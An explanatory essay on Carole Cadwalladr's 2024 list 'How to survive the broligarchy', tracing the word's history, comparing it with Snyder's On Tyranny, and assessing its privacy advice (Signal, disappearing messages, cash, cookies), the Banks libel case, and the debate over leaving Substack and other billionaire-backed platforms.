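# Carole Cadwalladr's "How to Survive the Broligarchy": its advice on privacy, platforms and political resistance

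## Where the twenty lessons came from and how they spread

Carole Cadwalladr's *How to survive the broligarchy* (2024) is a list of twenty lessons for people who expect an authoritarian government to rule with the help of large technology companies. Cadwalladr, a British investigative journalist, published it in the London Sunday newspaper The Observer on 17 November 2024, twelve days after Donald Trump won his second US presidential election. Each lesson has a heading, often a command, followed by a few sentences. Some give advice on phones and data, such as paying in cash or downloading an encrypted messaging app, while others are about nerve, friendship and jokes.

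Cadwalladr wrote for The Observer and its then sister paper, The Guardian, for about twenty years. In 2018 she helped expose Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on 87 million Facebook users without their consent. A year later she spoke about Facebook and the Brexit referendum at TED, a technology conference that puts its talks online, and a Brexit donor sued her for libel. Much of the list draws on the lawsuit and the online abuse that came with it.

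### The word "broligarchy"

"Broligarchy" combines "bro", as in the brash "tech bro" of Silicon Valley, with "oligarchy", rule by a wealthy few. Merriam-Webster defines it as "an oligarchy of tech bros". Cadwalladr uses the word for technology billionaires whose companies are allied with state power. She calls the kind of government they make possible "technoauthoritarianism", which she describes as tyranny plus surveillance tools. Academics have since adopted the word "broligarchy". Phipps (2026) suggests in *Conceptualising broligarchy* that it could mean a new fusion of wealth, cultural reach and control over infrastructure.

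Cadwalladr says she coined the word "broligarchy" in July 2024, according to the "About" page of her newsletter, *How to Survive the Broligarchy*. Her literary agency, Susanna Lea Associates, gives the date as June in a text also titled *How to Survive the Broligarchy*. The July date fits with her Guardian article of 20 July on the technology billionaires courting Trump, in which she described "a new super-class of broligarchs".

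But the word is much older than that. *Broligach (bro + oligarch)*, by the etymologist Popik, cites a July 2003 use in a windsurfing newsgroup, where it meant a small group of bros who control a surf spot. The technology sense also came before her article. In March 2018, days after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, a Twitter user added the hashtag #Broligarch to a complaint about Facebook selling people's information to political advertisers. The Wordorigins entry *broligarchy* (2024) cites another tweet, from May 2018, that calls Elon Musk a "Broligarch", and a post on the social network Threads that used the phrase "Tech Broligarchy" the day before Cadwalladr's article appeared.

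Cadwalladr did not invent the word "broligarch" and was not the first to apply it to Silicon Valley. She may well have arrived at it independently, since the pun is an easy one, and she can fairly claim to have made it famous. The Wordorigins entry records no use of it in the mainstream press before hers and a jump in social media use afterwards, and Merriam-Webster traces the tech-billionaire sense to her. The sociologist Brooke Harrington was writing about "broligarchs" in The Atlantic two weeks later. A bigger surge came in January 2025, when Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and other technology executives gathered to celebrate Trump's inauguration, as Prospect's *The rise of the broligarchy* (2025) recounts.

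### Column, reprint and talk

Cadwalladr wrote the list in 2024, two months before Trump took office, so her descriptions of what his administration would do should be judged as forecasts. People often date the list to 2025 because she reused its title that year for a newsletter and a podcast, and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *How to Survive the “Broligarchy”* is an interview with her from the same year.

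In February 2025, Cadwalladr reprinted all twenty lessons in *How to Survive the Broligarchy*, with a new introduction in which she said that pretty much everything she had predicted had come to pass. The reprint was out by 26 February, when a blogger recommended the newsletter in *Surviving the Broligarchy* (2025). A line above the lessons wrongly dates the original to "November 17, 2017", which has probably misled a few people. The original cannot be that old, because lesson 7 mentions the Washington Post's refusal to endorse Kamala Harris in October 2024. Otherwise the text looks unchanged, since the lessons that readers copied from the column in November 2024 match the reprint word for word.

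With the reprint, Cadwalladr renamed her newsletter after the list and launched the podcast, which she called a "scrappy pilot". Her first guests were Claire Wardle, a Cornell professor who studies misinformation, and Mark Little, a foreign correspondent turned technology entrepreneur. They talked mostly about how the press was covering Trump's government. Cadwalladr described the original column there as a handbook for self-protection and a manifesto for fighting back against the companies.

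Cadwalladr returned to TED on 8 April 2025, according to China Heritage's *Contra Trump*. Her seventeen-minute talk, "This Is What a Digital Coup Looks Like", is separate from the list. She published the transcript in *Speaking truth to tech gods*, with an account of the week. She told the audience to learn to "digitally disobey" by rejecting cookies (the small files that websites use to recognise a visitor), withholding their real names and downloading the encrypted messaging app Signal. She also asked them to give money to the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and to use copyright law while it still exists. Signal is the only tool she recommended in both the list and the talk. The talk leaves out the list's advice to pay in cash, use disappearing messages and stay on terms with opponents. The twenty lessons don't mention cookies, false names or copyright.

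Cadwalladr gave the talk at TED, which she calls Silicon Valley's "sacred ground", and many of the people she was accusing had friends, employers or investments in the room. She told the heads of the technology companies that they were collaborators in "a regime of fear and cruelty". She showed a TED talk that ChatGPT had written in her style and told Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that his company had trained ChatGPT on her work without her consent. Altman was due to speak at the same conference that Friday. The transcript records cheers and a good deal of applause, but she also felt "waves of hostility" from some of the audience. The next day Palmer Luckey, a defence contractor and Trump supporter, stood on the same stage beside an autonomous missile and got a standing ovation.

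### The lessons beside Snyder's

Cadwalladr's numbering follows no strict order of subject. Sorted by what they ask of the reader, with her numbers in brackets, the twenty lessons fall out roughly like this:

- Recognise what is happening: When someone tells you who they are, believe them (1); Journalists are first, but everyone else is next (2); To name is to understand (3); If that sounds scary, it's because that's the plan (4)
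- Refuse to give way: You have more power than you think (5); Do not kiss the ring (6); Know who you are (7)
- Guard personal information: Protect your private life (8); Throw up the Kool-Aid (9); Think of your personal data as nude selfies (11); Pay in cash (14)
- Keep and widen your circle: Listen to women of colour (10); Even dickheads love their dogs (13); Find allies in unlikely places (16)
- Hold on to facts: Don't buy the bullshit (12); Remember (15); There is such a thing as truth (17)
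- Outlast the billionaires: Plan (18); Take the piss (19); They are not gods (20)

Cadwalladr calls the list a homage to Timothy Snyder, a Yale historian whose short book *On Tyranny* came out in 2017. Snyder had first circulated his own twenty lessons soon after the 2016 election, so both lists began as quick responses to a Trump victory. *Twenty Lessons for Fighting Tyranny* (Snyder, 2022) gives the book's lessons in full, and comparing the two lists shows that Cadwalladr drew on them quite selectively.

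Three of Snyder's ideas carry over almost intact. His opening command is "Do not obey in advance", meaning that people guess what a more repressive government will want, offer it unasked, and so teach the government what it can get away with. In lesson 6, "WAIT FOR THE MEMO", Cadwalladr turns this into something closer to a test, in which nobody needs to submit until an actual order arrives. Snyder's "Establish a private life" becomes her "Protect your private life", and his "Believe in truth" becomes "There is such a thing as truth". Her warning about what a hostile legal team could do with a person's messages also has a precedent in Snyder, who advised readers to resolve any legal trouble because nastier rulers use what they know about people.

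Snyder and Cadwalladr disagree about who is doing the watching. Snyder has rulers in mind, and his technical advice is modest: clear your computer of malware, assume that email is public, use the internet less. Cadwalladr starts with the companies. She tells readers to act as if they live in East Germany and Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is the Stasi, its secret police. Most of what she adds follows from this focus on companies. Snyder has no equivalent of her lessons on treating personal data like nude selfies or purging oneself of "tech bro poison", and he never suggests ridicule as a weapon. Mockery may be more useful against a handful of very rich men whose standing rests partly on admiration than against a secret police force.

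Cadwalladr also drops a lot of Snyder's material, including the one-party state, torch-carrying paramilitaries, the advice to armed police and soldiers, swastikas on walls, governments exploiting terrorist attacks, patriotism, and the readiness to die for freedom. Some of these omissions simply reflect her list's focus on technology. The loss of ordinary politics seems more serious. Snyder tells readers to defend the rules of elections, join organisations, set up regular donations and march with new friends. Cadwalladr doesn't tell anyone to vote, join an organisation or march in any of her twenty lessons. She wants emergency committees inside American institutions, unlikely allies and a "30-year road map", but doesn't say who would draw it up. By April 2025 she had moved some way back towards Snyder. She said in the talk that a better internet would take a movement, and wrote in the accompanying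 newsletter that the labour and civil rights movements were fundamental to it.

In lesson 7, Cadwalladr recounts that Snyder happened to telephone while she was writing, and that she asked him for updated advice. He answered, "Know what you stand for and what you think is good." This is vaguer than anything in his own list and offers readers little practical guidance. But it explains why lesson 7 follows lesson 6, which asks people to hold out until they receive an explicit order. That is hard for someone who has not decided beforehand what they would refuse. Cadwalladr reused the phrase at the end of her TED talk, saying that she and her supporters "know what we stand for" and asking Silicon Valley whether it did.

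### How far it travelled

Cadwalladr and her agency both say the column "went viral", but neither gives a number. The evidence for the claim consists of reposts and recommendations.

There are firmer figures for her newsletter and talks. Cadwalladr thanked 55,000 subscribers when she reprinted the list in February 2025. By 22 August 2026, the sign-up page on Cadwalladr (2026), *The Jason Arday Reckoning*, a post about the conduct of the British media, showed over 123,000. The readership more than doubled in eighteen months, but the list explains only part of the growth, because in that time she also gave the TED talk, left The Observer, helped to start a news outlet called The Nerve and kept reporting on other subjects. She also became a familiar interview guest. A hostile column, The Spectator's *British journalist talks America’s ‘authoritarian culture’ with Jon Stewart* (2025), put her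 following on the social network Bluesky at over 200,000, and in May 2026 she discussed the broligarchy with Germany's international broadcaster, DW, in *Inside the Broligarchy* (2026).

The 2025 talk had 1.7 million views by 13 December of that year, according to *Carole Cadwalladr* (2025) from RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, which called it the most viewed TED talk of the year. Cadwalladr's 2019 talk had reached five million views by April 2025, after six years. The newer talk had been out for only eight months and may still catch up.

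The earliest recommendations came from American bloggers. On 18 November 2024, a day after publication, the journalist Gillmor (2024), in *Essentials, November 18, 2024*, judged that Cadwalladr was writing mainly for people who had publicly opposed Trump, but found plenty in the list for "regular folks" and warned that it should not be anyone's only guide. Jason Kottke, who has run a popular weblog since the 1990s, called some of the lessons excellent and sent his readers back to Snyder's list too. But in a later post, *It’s a Coup, But It’s Not Just Musk’s Coup*, he objected that one of Cadwalladr's newsletters was almost entirely about Musk, when Trump's executive branch and the Republican Congress were taking full part in what was happening.

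Kottke reproduced lessons 1, 2, 5 and 15. A week after publication, demmiblue (2024), a member of the forum Democratic Underground, copied lessons 2, 5, 7, 10 and 15 in the post *How to survive the broligarchy*. Neither included any of the four lessons on personal information, which contain nearly all of the list's practical instructions. Gillmor quoted the first two lessons, and the research blog BeSpacific introduced its repost of the column with lesson 2. This sample is tiny, but it suggests that the list first circulated as a political warning, and that someone who read it second-hand could easily have missed the privacy advice.

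The marketing writer Smith drew up "10 Steps to Beat the Broligarchs" from the talk, beginning with cookies, real names and Signal. The list is not a shortened version of the twenty lessons, and it needs to be read with care because two of its steps were jokes that made the audience laugh. Step 4 is "Don't bomb Yemen" and step 5 warns against adding the editor of The Atlantic to your group chats. The month before the talk, senior US officials had discussed air strikes on Yemen in a Signal group to which they had accidentally added that editor. Smith also credits one of Cadwalladr's better lines, on looking after facts because "you'll miss them when they've gone", to the Facebook whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams. Other admirers passed the talk along. *Carole Cadwalladr Warns of 'Digital Coup' in TED Talk*, a newsletter post from The Nerd Reich, urged readers to share it with everyone they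 knew.

A book may follow. Susanna Lea Associates lists a 180-page *How to Survive the Broligarchy*, subtitled "A handbook to fight back against technoauthoritarianism". In it, Cadwalladr would combine stories from the technology world with practical steps and argue that people who give up their digital rights also give up their civil rights. The agency names no publisher or publication date, so the book is best treated as a proposal for now.

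## Protecting private data

Cadwalladr's lessons on personal information draw mostly on the libel suit that Arron Banks brought against her. Banks is a British businessman who had put £8 million to £9 million into the campaign to leave the European Union. In lesson 11, "Think of your personal data as nude selfies", Cadwalladr recalls handing 40,000 emails, messages and documents to his lawyers, an experience that left her "paralysed and terrified". She asks readers to think what a hostile legal team would make of their own message history.

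### The Banks case

Banks sued Cadwalladr, but not TED or The Guardian, over a sentence in her 2019 TED talk that said he had lied about his "covert relationship with the Russian Government", and over a tweet that repeated the claim. English libel courts settle on a single meaning for disputed words, and in December 2019 a judge decided that Cadwalladr's words accused Banks of lying about a secret relationship with Russia in relation to illegal foreign funding of campaigns. She said she had never meant that and accepted that it would be untrue. She dropped her defence of truth and argued instead that she had reasonably believed the talk was in the public interest.

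After a five-day High Court trial, Steyn (2022) dismissed Banks's whole claim against Cadwalladr in *Banks v Cadwalladr*. The public interest defence covered her talk until 29 April 2020, when the Electoral Commission publicly accepted the National Crime Agency's finding that there was no evidence Banks had committed criminal offences. The defence failed after that date, but Banks had not proved that the talk was still seriously harming his reputation. In February 2023 the Court of Appeal disagreed with Steyn about the harm, which made Cadwalladr liable for later views of a video on a website she did not control. Banks lost his appeal over her tweet.

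The Court of Appeal's *Banks -v- Cadwalladr (costs order)* (2023) records agreed damages of £35,000 and requires Cadwalladr to pay about £1.24 million in costs. Of that total, £790,634 was repayment of money Banks had paid towards her costs after losing in the High Court. The rest was an interim payment of £400,000 towards 60% of his High Court costs, with the final sum still to be settled, and £52,000 for a third of his appeal costs.

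Cadwalladr has taken the costs decision to the European Court of Human Rights. The case was still open in July 2026, when she wrote in *Farage, the money launderer and me* (Cadwalladr, 2026) that it "may take years". In Britain, the Court of Appeal rejected her argument that the order was a "penalty" for lawful speech in a further ruling, *Banks -v- Cadwalladr*, and the Supreme Court found no arguable point of law in November 2023.

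Nineteen press-freedom organisations called Banks's libel suit a SLAPP, a "strategic lawsuit against public participation", which uses the law to silence a critic. Steyn thought the label "neither fair nor apt", since Cadwalladr had no defence of truth and only a partial defence of public interest, and considered it legitimate for Banks to seek vindication. The UK Anti-SLAPP Coalition (2023) kept using the label after the Supreme Court's refusal, in a statement whose signatories included Cadwalladr's publishers, The Guardian and The Observer. English law had no statutory test for a SLAPP when Steyn ruled. The first judgment to apply one, under a 2023 act on economic crime, came in March 2026, according to RPC's *Take 10* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm that defended Cadwalladr at trial. A claimant with a real grievance can still ruin a freelance journalist by pursuing it, so Steyn's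 finding does not settle whether the costs of English libel cases deter reporting.

In her 2025 talk, Cadwalladr said that the first forensic searches of her phone and laptop "yielded 40,000 pieces of data", including voice memos. Banks's lawyers may have received far fewer. In English cases, each side's lawyers normally search their own client's records and hand over what is relevant, a process called disclosure (discovery in the United States).

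Old messages can also help the person who kept them. Steyn relied more on emails, taped interviews and tweets from the time than on anyone's memory. Cadwalladr's defence depended on what she had known and believed in April 2019, which would have been hard to show if she had deleted her messages. Banks may be the better illustration of lesson 11. He had given about 11,000 emails and texts to a friendly journalist without conditions, and he seemed to Steyn far angrier about how Cadwalladr had obtained his emails than about anything she had said about him.

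### Signal and WhatsApp

The most useful technical advice in the list is to download Signal and turn on disappearing messages (Lesson 14). Signal uses end-to-end encryption, which means the sender's phone scrambles each message with a key that only the sender's and recipient's phones hold. Signal's servers carry the scrambled message but cannot read it. WhatsApp also uses end-to-end encryption, with a protocol that Signal's developers wrote, so Meta cannot read ordinary WhatsApp messages in transit.

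The two apps differ much more over metadata, which is information about a message rather than its content. The Intercept's *Subpoena to Encrypted App Provider Highlights Overbroad FBI Requests for Information* (2016) describes it as who people communicate with, when and how often. American investigators can usually get these records with a subpoena, which in most places doesn't need a judge's approval. For a journalist's source or a protest organiser, exposure of a contact list could be as damaging as exposure of the messages.

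Signal's *Government Requests* page collects the legal demands that Signal has been able to publish. In a 2026 entry about another grand jury subpoena, Signal explained that it encrypts contacts, groups and profile names as well as messages, and never collects much of the metadata that other services log. An earlier grand jury in Washington asked for only two facts about each of 37 phone numbers: when the account was created and when it last connected. Those are the only facts Signal can provide, as it said in its response to a California subpoena.

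WhatsApp can hand over more data. Under its *Guide for Law Enforcement*, a US court order can produce the numbers a user has blocked, and a search warrant can produce profile photos, group information and the user's address book. WhatsApp does not ordinarily keep messages, or logs of them, after delivery. Under its *Privacy Policy*, it collects contacts from users who choose to upload them and links groups to their members' accounts. It can also read group names and descriptions, so a name like "Thursday's protest" could reveal a group's purpose.

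The lack of a log doesn't stop WhatsApp from recording future contacts. Rolling Stone's *FBI Document Says the Feds Can Get Your WhatsApp Data* drew on a 2021 FBI guide to messaging apps. The guide singled out WhatsApp for how fast it responded to a "pen register", an order to capture the source and destination of each future message. Android Authority reported that the data came every 15 minutes. According to the guide, investigators could also get round the encryption by making Apple hand over the key to an iCloud backup that contained WhatsApp messages. WhatsApp has since introduced encrypted backups, but users have to switch them on.

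Cadwalladr is right to prefer Signal, at least for anyone who fears that a government will work out who their friends are. But Signal would not have spared her the searches in the Banks case, because a litigant asks for messages from the person who holds them in readable form, rather than from the company.

### When disappearing messages don't disappear

Disappearing messages are deleted from both phones after a set time. They work only if the other person cooperates, because a recipient can take a screenshot or photograph the screen. Copies can also survive by accident.

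In April 2026, 404 Media's *FBI Extracts Suspect’s Deleted Signal Messages Saved in iPhone Notification Database* reported that the FBI had recovered incoming Signal messages from a defendant's iPhone after the app had been removed. The evidence emerged in a trial over an attack on an immigration detention centre in Texas. The iPhone had saved the text of message notifications in a database outside Signal's control, where forensic software could find it, so the FBI did not have to break Signal's encryption. The method requires physical access to the phone.

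Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.4.2 and iPadOS 26.4.2* (22 April 2026) acknowledges that devices could keep notifications "marked for deletion" and announces a fix. The update also deletes copies already saved on a phone, according to 404 Media's *Apple Fixes Bug That Let FBI Extract Deleted Signal Messages*. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Apple fixes bug that allowed forensic access to deleted notifications* points out that the update does nothing about notifications the user has not deleted.

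Cadwalladr doesn't mention the remedy, a setting that keeps both the sender's name and the message out of Signal's notifications. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, explains how to use it in guidance from April 2026. On an iPhone, the option is "No Name or Content", under Settings, Notifications, Show. WhatsApp's nearest equivalent, available only on iPhones, hides the message preview. EFF (2026) adds that most apps route notifications through Apple's or Google's servers, where the companies can see at least which app sent one and when. Signal sends only a ping that wakes the app.

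There is a legal trap as well. Once people expect a lawsuit, they generally have to preserve evidence that bears on it, and that includes switching off automatic deletion. In *FTC v. Noland*, a 2021 case about an alleged pyramid scheme, the defendants moved to Signal and set their messages to auto-delete just after learning that a US regulator was investigating them. The judge allowed the court to presume that the missing messages would have hurt their case. Lesson 11 warns of lawsuits and lesson 14 recommends deletion, and a frightened reader could easily combine them in the wrong order. A short timer is a sensible habit in quiet times. After a solicitor's letter arrives, the first step should be to ask a lawyer what to keep. (Lesson 12, which tells journalists to email rather than chat by phone, creates more of the records that lesson 11 warns about.)

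### Cookies, names, cash and children

Refusing cookies, which Cadwalladr recommended in the talk, reduces tracking slightly. An advertising company with code on thousands of websites can store an identifying number in a visitor's browser as a cookie and read it again on each site. Refusing cookies prevents this, but a site can still recognise someone who logs in, and browsers reveal other details, such as screen size and installed fonts, that can identify one machine among many. Phone apps mostly track people by other means.

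Withholding a real name protects mainly against other users, including online mobs like the one that went after Cadwalladr. The company running the service can usually connect a made-up name to a phone number, an email address or a device, and so can the authorities. Meta's *Information for law enforcement authorities* lists email addresses, credit card details and recent IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection) among the records that authorities can obtain with a subpoena. Cadwalladr set no limits on the advice, but a false name that is fine in a newspaper's comment section may be a crime on a bank form.

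Lesson 14 is headed "Pay in cash", and Cadwalladr explains it by asking what an international drug trafficker would do. Cash keeps a purchase out of the records of banks, card networks and the companies that buy data from them. But the buyer's phone still reports its position to the mobile network throughout the trip, and perhaps to several apps. Lesson 9, "Throw up the Kool-Aid", describes phones as tracking their owners even as they sleep, yet neither lesson suggests leaving the phone at home. Loyalty cards also record purchases made in cash. The advice works poorly for large purchases, because American businesses must report cash payments of more than $10,000.

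Cadwalladr told the TED audience that people would one day regard letting companies harvest a child's data from birth as child abuse, but she gave no instructions for preventing it. That is a stretch, since many parents have little say over the software a school uses. They can still keep photographs off public accounts and leave a birth date out of a form that doesn't need it. US law also requires online services aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information, so a parent can refuse.

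### One person, three adversaries

Security trainers usually begin with a threat model, which states whom a person is protecting information from, what those people can do and what harm a breach would do. Cadwalladr skips this step and treats every data point as a weapon. Her measures look very different when judged against particular opponents.

A hypothetical tenant in Chicago volunteers with a migrants' support group and is in a dispute with her landlord. An advertising company wants to know what she buys, and the landlord's lawyers want her messages. A federal agency is interested in the support group, and can buy data, demand it from companies or seize her phone.

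| Measure | Advertising company | Landlord's lawyers | Federal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing cookies | Cuts some tracking between websites; logins and apps still identify her | No real effect | Leaves slightly less browsing data for sale |
| False name | Weak, because her phone number and device give her away | None: she must disclose relevant accounts under any name | Weak against a subpoena for account records |
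| Signal | Keeps her messages and contacts out of advertising profiles | None: her own phone holds readable copies | Strong against a demand to Signal, weak if agents can unlock her phone |
| Disappearing messages | Adds little to Signal | Helps only with messages deleted before she expected a lawsuit; the other person may have copies | Helps if agents seize the phone later, unless notifications kept the text |
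| Cash | Hides purchases, unless she scans a loyalty card | Leaves no itemised record, though bank statements show withdrawals | Hides the purchase but not where her phone was |

None of the five measures protects the tenant much against the landlord, although a hostile litigant is the kind of adversary Cadwalladr knows best. The tenant's best protection there is to write less down, which is roughly the advice of lesson 11. Signal is easy to install and worth using against the agency, but no measure in the table stops the agency from buying her location.

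### Lesson 10 and immigration enforcement

Lesson 10, "Listen to women of colour", addresses that danger more directly than the lessons on tools. Cadwalladr argues that everything bad on the internet happened to women of colour first. She points to the use of technology to profile and target immigrants, and warns readers that they are next.

In 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought access to Webloc, a tracking tool from the surveillance company Penlink. ICE documents reviewed by 404 Media describe billions of location records from hundreds of millions of phones, with new data every day. Such data typically comes from ordinary apps, whose advertising software passes a phone's location to brokers. A Webloc user can mark an area on a map, see which phones were there and track one to its owner's home. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to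 get a person's long-term location history from a phone company, but US agencies have maintained that the ruling does not cover data they can buy.

The purchase supports an important part of the warning. Brokers collect location data from citizens and immigrants alike, so ICE needs no new technology to look up a citizen. The purchase doesn't show that ICE has done so on any scale. It is also irrelevant to the claim that women of colour suffered every online harm first, which is too broad to check.

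The practical advice offers too little protection against this danger, because refusing cookies on websites does not stop an app from reading the phone's location. It would be more useful to deny location access to apps that can work without it, and to delete or switch off the phone's advertising identifier, a number that lets brokers link records from different apps. Cadwalladr recommends neither step in the list or the talk.

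### Is Meta the Stasi?

In lesson 8, "Protect your private life", Cadwalladr refers readers to Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and to *The Lives of Others*, a film about Stasi surveillance in 1980s East Berlin. She then advises them to act as if Meta were the Stasi, and adds, "It is." In the talk, she said that the Stasi "kept detailed files on almost one in three of their citizens", and that this was nothing compared to what Google has on everyone.

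The figure for Stasi files is within the usual range. Historians' estimates run to around six million people with files, in a country of some sixteen million, which would be more than a third. But some counts include about two million West Germans in the six million, which would lower the East German share to a quarter. The word "detailed" is more doubtful, because an entry in the Stasi's card index could refer to a thick dossier or to very little.

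Cadwalladr has a strong case on scale. More than three billion people use Meta's services, and the company holds more data on more people than any secret police force ever has. According to Meta, American authorities can obtain subscriber details with a subpoena, message headers with a court order, and stored content with a search warrant. An authoritarian government would inherit all of this without recruiting informers.

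Unlike the Stasi, which collected data to keep a party in power, Meta collects it to sell advertising. The Stasi could also arrest and interrogate people and wreck their careers and marriages, while Meta can close their accounts. American investigators need legal authority to compel Meta to hand over data, and a judge's warrant if they want stored content. The Stasi, as an arm of the state, had no such obstacle. WhatsApp is the weakest example on Cadwalladr's list of Meta services because Meta can't read its messages, whereas the Stasi steamed open letters.

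Cadwalladr's advice to act as if Meta were the Stasi is decent for someone with reason to fear the government, because data that a company collects for advertising today will still be there if the law changes. Her further claim that Meta is the Stasi is false, and it could mislead people about where the danger lies. The Stasi both watched East Germans and punished them. Dozens of companies watch an American with an ordinary phone, most of which she has never heard of, and any of them may sell her data to an agency that can punish her.

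## Leaving billionaire-owned platforms and building independent media

Cadwalladr compares Meta to the Stasi, but none of her twenty lessons tells readers to close their Facebook or Instagram accounts. Lesson 9 comes closest, but it doesn't name a company to leave. The list doesn't mention starting new publications either. Cadwalladr raised that idea in February 2025, when she called for "a new media built from the ground up" in partnership with readers. She was about to lose her place at The Observer, and she saw "green shoots" of a media system not owned by corporations or oligarchs. She made the appeal on Substack, a newsletter company with Silicon Valley investors, and an admirer objected within two months.

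### Lesson 12 and the Facebook settlement

Lesson 12, "Don't buy the bullshit", is for employed journalists. Cadwalladr tells them to refuse off-the-record briefings, in which an official talks on condition that the reporter does not publish what is said. She also tells them to refuse access interviews, because a company can deny further interviews to a reporter who was too hard on an executive. She advises them to email rather than chat on the phone, presumably because a reporter can hold a spokesman to a written answer.

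Cadwalladr cites as evidence a ruling by America's financial regulator that Facebook had lied to her and another reporter, and a $100 million penalty that the company accepted. The penalty is real, but the rest of her account needs correcting.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued Facebook in July 2019 for misleading investors. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2019), Facebook knew by December 2015 that a researcher had improperly passed user data to Cambridge Analytica, yet until March 2018 its filings described such misuse as something that might happen. The complaint cites Facebook's statements to reporters as supporting evidence. From February 2017, Facebook's press staff pointed reporters to Cambridge Analytica's denial, and at least twice that March they said that their investigation had "not uncovered anything that suggests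 wrongdoing". The complaint names The Intercept, which printed the line, but not Cadwalladr. She may well have received the same statement, since she was reporting on Cambridge Analytica at the time.

Facebook settled "without admitting or denying" the SEC's allegations (SEC, *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors*, 2019), and a judge entered the agreed judgment, so no court decided whether Facebook's staff had lied. The money went into a fund for people who had bought Facebook shares between January 2016 and March 2018 (SEC, 2022).

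The complaint does support the advice to get answers in writing, because the SEC could quote Facebook's misleading line two years after a reporter printed it. Refusing secret briefings would not have helped, since Facebook's staff gave the line for publication. Email adds to the records that lesson 11 warns about, but a journalist can limit the risk by emailing only press officers, whose answers are meant for the public anyway, and keeping Signal for confidential sources. Cadwalladr doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of contact.

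### What stays behind

Someone who leaves Facebook loses touch with the people and groups who use only Facebook, and each of them has little reason to leave until the others do. Writers can also lose income. Taylor Lorenz, a technology reporter with 87,000 readers on Substack, opened an account on the membership site Patreon as a way to leave Substack, but only three readers backed her there.

How easily a writer can leave a platform depends largely on whether they have their readers' email addresses. With an email list, they can reach the same people from a new platform the next day. The table compares three newsletter services with X, Bluesky and the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers (including Mastodon servers) that can exchange posts.

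| Platform | Owner | Funding | Cost to a writer | What a writer can take away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Elon Musk controls it | Mainly advertising and subscriptions | Free, with paid extras | Posts, but not followers |
| Bluesky | Private company | Investors, including Blockchain Capital | Free | The account and its followers, if another compatible server will host them; no email addresses |
| Fediverse | No single owner | Mostly donations and volunteers | Free, or the cost of running a server | Followers, between Mastodon servers; no email addresses |
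| Substack | Founders and investors, including Andreessen Horowitz | Venture capital and a share of subscriptions | 10% of paid subscriptions | Posts and the email list, but not people who only follow in the app |
| Ghost | Non-profit | Hosting fees | Flat fee, from $29 a month with paid subscriptions | Posts and the email list |
| Beehiiv | Private company | Venture capital and fees | Flat fee, plus 5–20% of revenue from adverts it supplies | Posts and the email list |

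Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies and hope to sell those stakes for far more. Substack has not disclosed the size of each investor's stake, according to Digiday's *Creators are ditching Substack over ideological shift in 2025* (2025). Ghost has no shareholders to pay, and its software is open source, so a dissatisfied customer can run the same program on another company's server. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that Ghost connected its sites to the Fediverse in 2025, which lets Mastodon users follow a Ghost newsletter from their own accounts.

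Leaving Substack is easier than leaving X, though it can be tedious. Writers can download their posts and subscriber list from a settings page, as Substack's *How do I export my posts?* explains. Paying readers usually need do nothing, because Substack and Ghost both take payments through the same company, Stripe. But some writers have a type of Stripe account that they cannot detach from Substack, and they have to recreate each subscription in a new one, according to Duke, in *Migrating someone who's on Stripe Connect Express*. (Duke runs a rival newsletter service.)

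### Rossini's criticism

In April 2025 Elena Rossini, a documentary filmmaker who writes about the Fediverse, watched Cadwalladr's second TED talk and thought it "phenomenal". But on Mastodon she called Cadwalladr's use of Bluesky and Substack "impossibly incongruous" after such a talk, because "crypto bros" owned Bluesky and Andreessen Horowitz funded Substack. She followed this with a long post, *This is what resistance to the digital coup looks like*.

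Rossini's main argument is that a famous critic of the broligarchy who uses only American, investor-funded platforms implicitly endorses them and leads her audience to believe that nobody can be heard anywhere else. Rossini thinks this belief is false and that spreading it helps the coup. She objects to Substack in particular because it hosts paid newsletters that promote hate speech and keeps a tenth of what they earn. She also argues that Cadwalladr is losing money by publishing there. Rossini had cancelled more than forty Substack newsletters, two of them paid, and would have liked to pay for Cadwalladr's but refused to do so on Substack.

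Mastodon users shared the thread hundreds of times and disagreed about it. Some were as surprised as Rossini. Others told her, in her paraphrase, to leave Cadwalladr alone because she "needs to make a living" and could reach a lot of people only on those platforms. One person called Rossini "absolutely despicable".

Rossini had suggested that Cadwalladr move the newsletter to Ghost without leaving either platform entirely. Cadwalladr could keep a Substack account for Notes, its feed of short posts, open a Fediverse account, and use a tool that posts to several networks at once. Rossini based this on "+1", a proposal by Ralf Stockmann of Berlin's central library that institutions keep their existing accounts and add one open network. She also offered to help writers set up their accounts, under the hashtag #AdoptAWriter.

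Cadwalladr does not appear to have answered, and by August Rossini had lost patience. Cadwalladr had appeared in a live Substack video with Carissa Véliz, the author of *Privacy Is Power*, and viewers had to give an email address to watch. Rossini wrote that Cadwalladr and Lorenz were "on the wrong side of history", though she admitted in the same post that she still depended on Apple and Amazon for her devices.

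Rossini's case against Substack is stronger than her case against Bluesky. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, backed Trump in 2024 and fits Cadwalladr's definition of a broligarch quite well. His firm part-owns Substack, which takes a cut of every paid subscription. Rossini overstates Substack's refusal to moderate, since it bans incitement to violence and removed five publications in January 2024, according to Digiday. In her August post, she says more carefully that Blockchain Capital, a cryptocurrency investor, funded Bluesky. That funding does not amount to an alliance with state power.

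The reply about earning a living is a fair defence of staying on Substack, but it doesn't explain why Cadwalladr could not also open a Mastodon account, which is free and would take her little time.

### What Substack costs and what it brings in

Rossini supported the claim that Cadwalladr was overpaying with a calculation from the journalist Micah Lee's *Not only is Substack right-wing broligarchy garbage*. Lee imagines a newsletter with 9,500 free subscribers and 500 who each pay $60 a year, which brings in $30,000. Substack takes 10%, or $3,000. Ghost takes no share but charged $99 a month for a list of 10,000, or $1,188 a year, so the writer would keep $1,812 more on Ghost.

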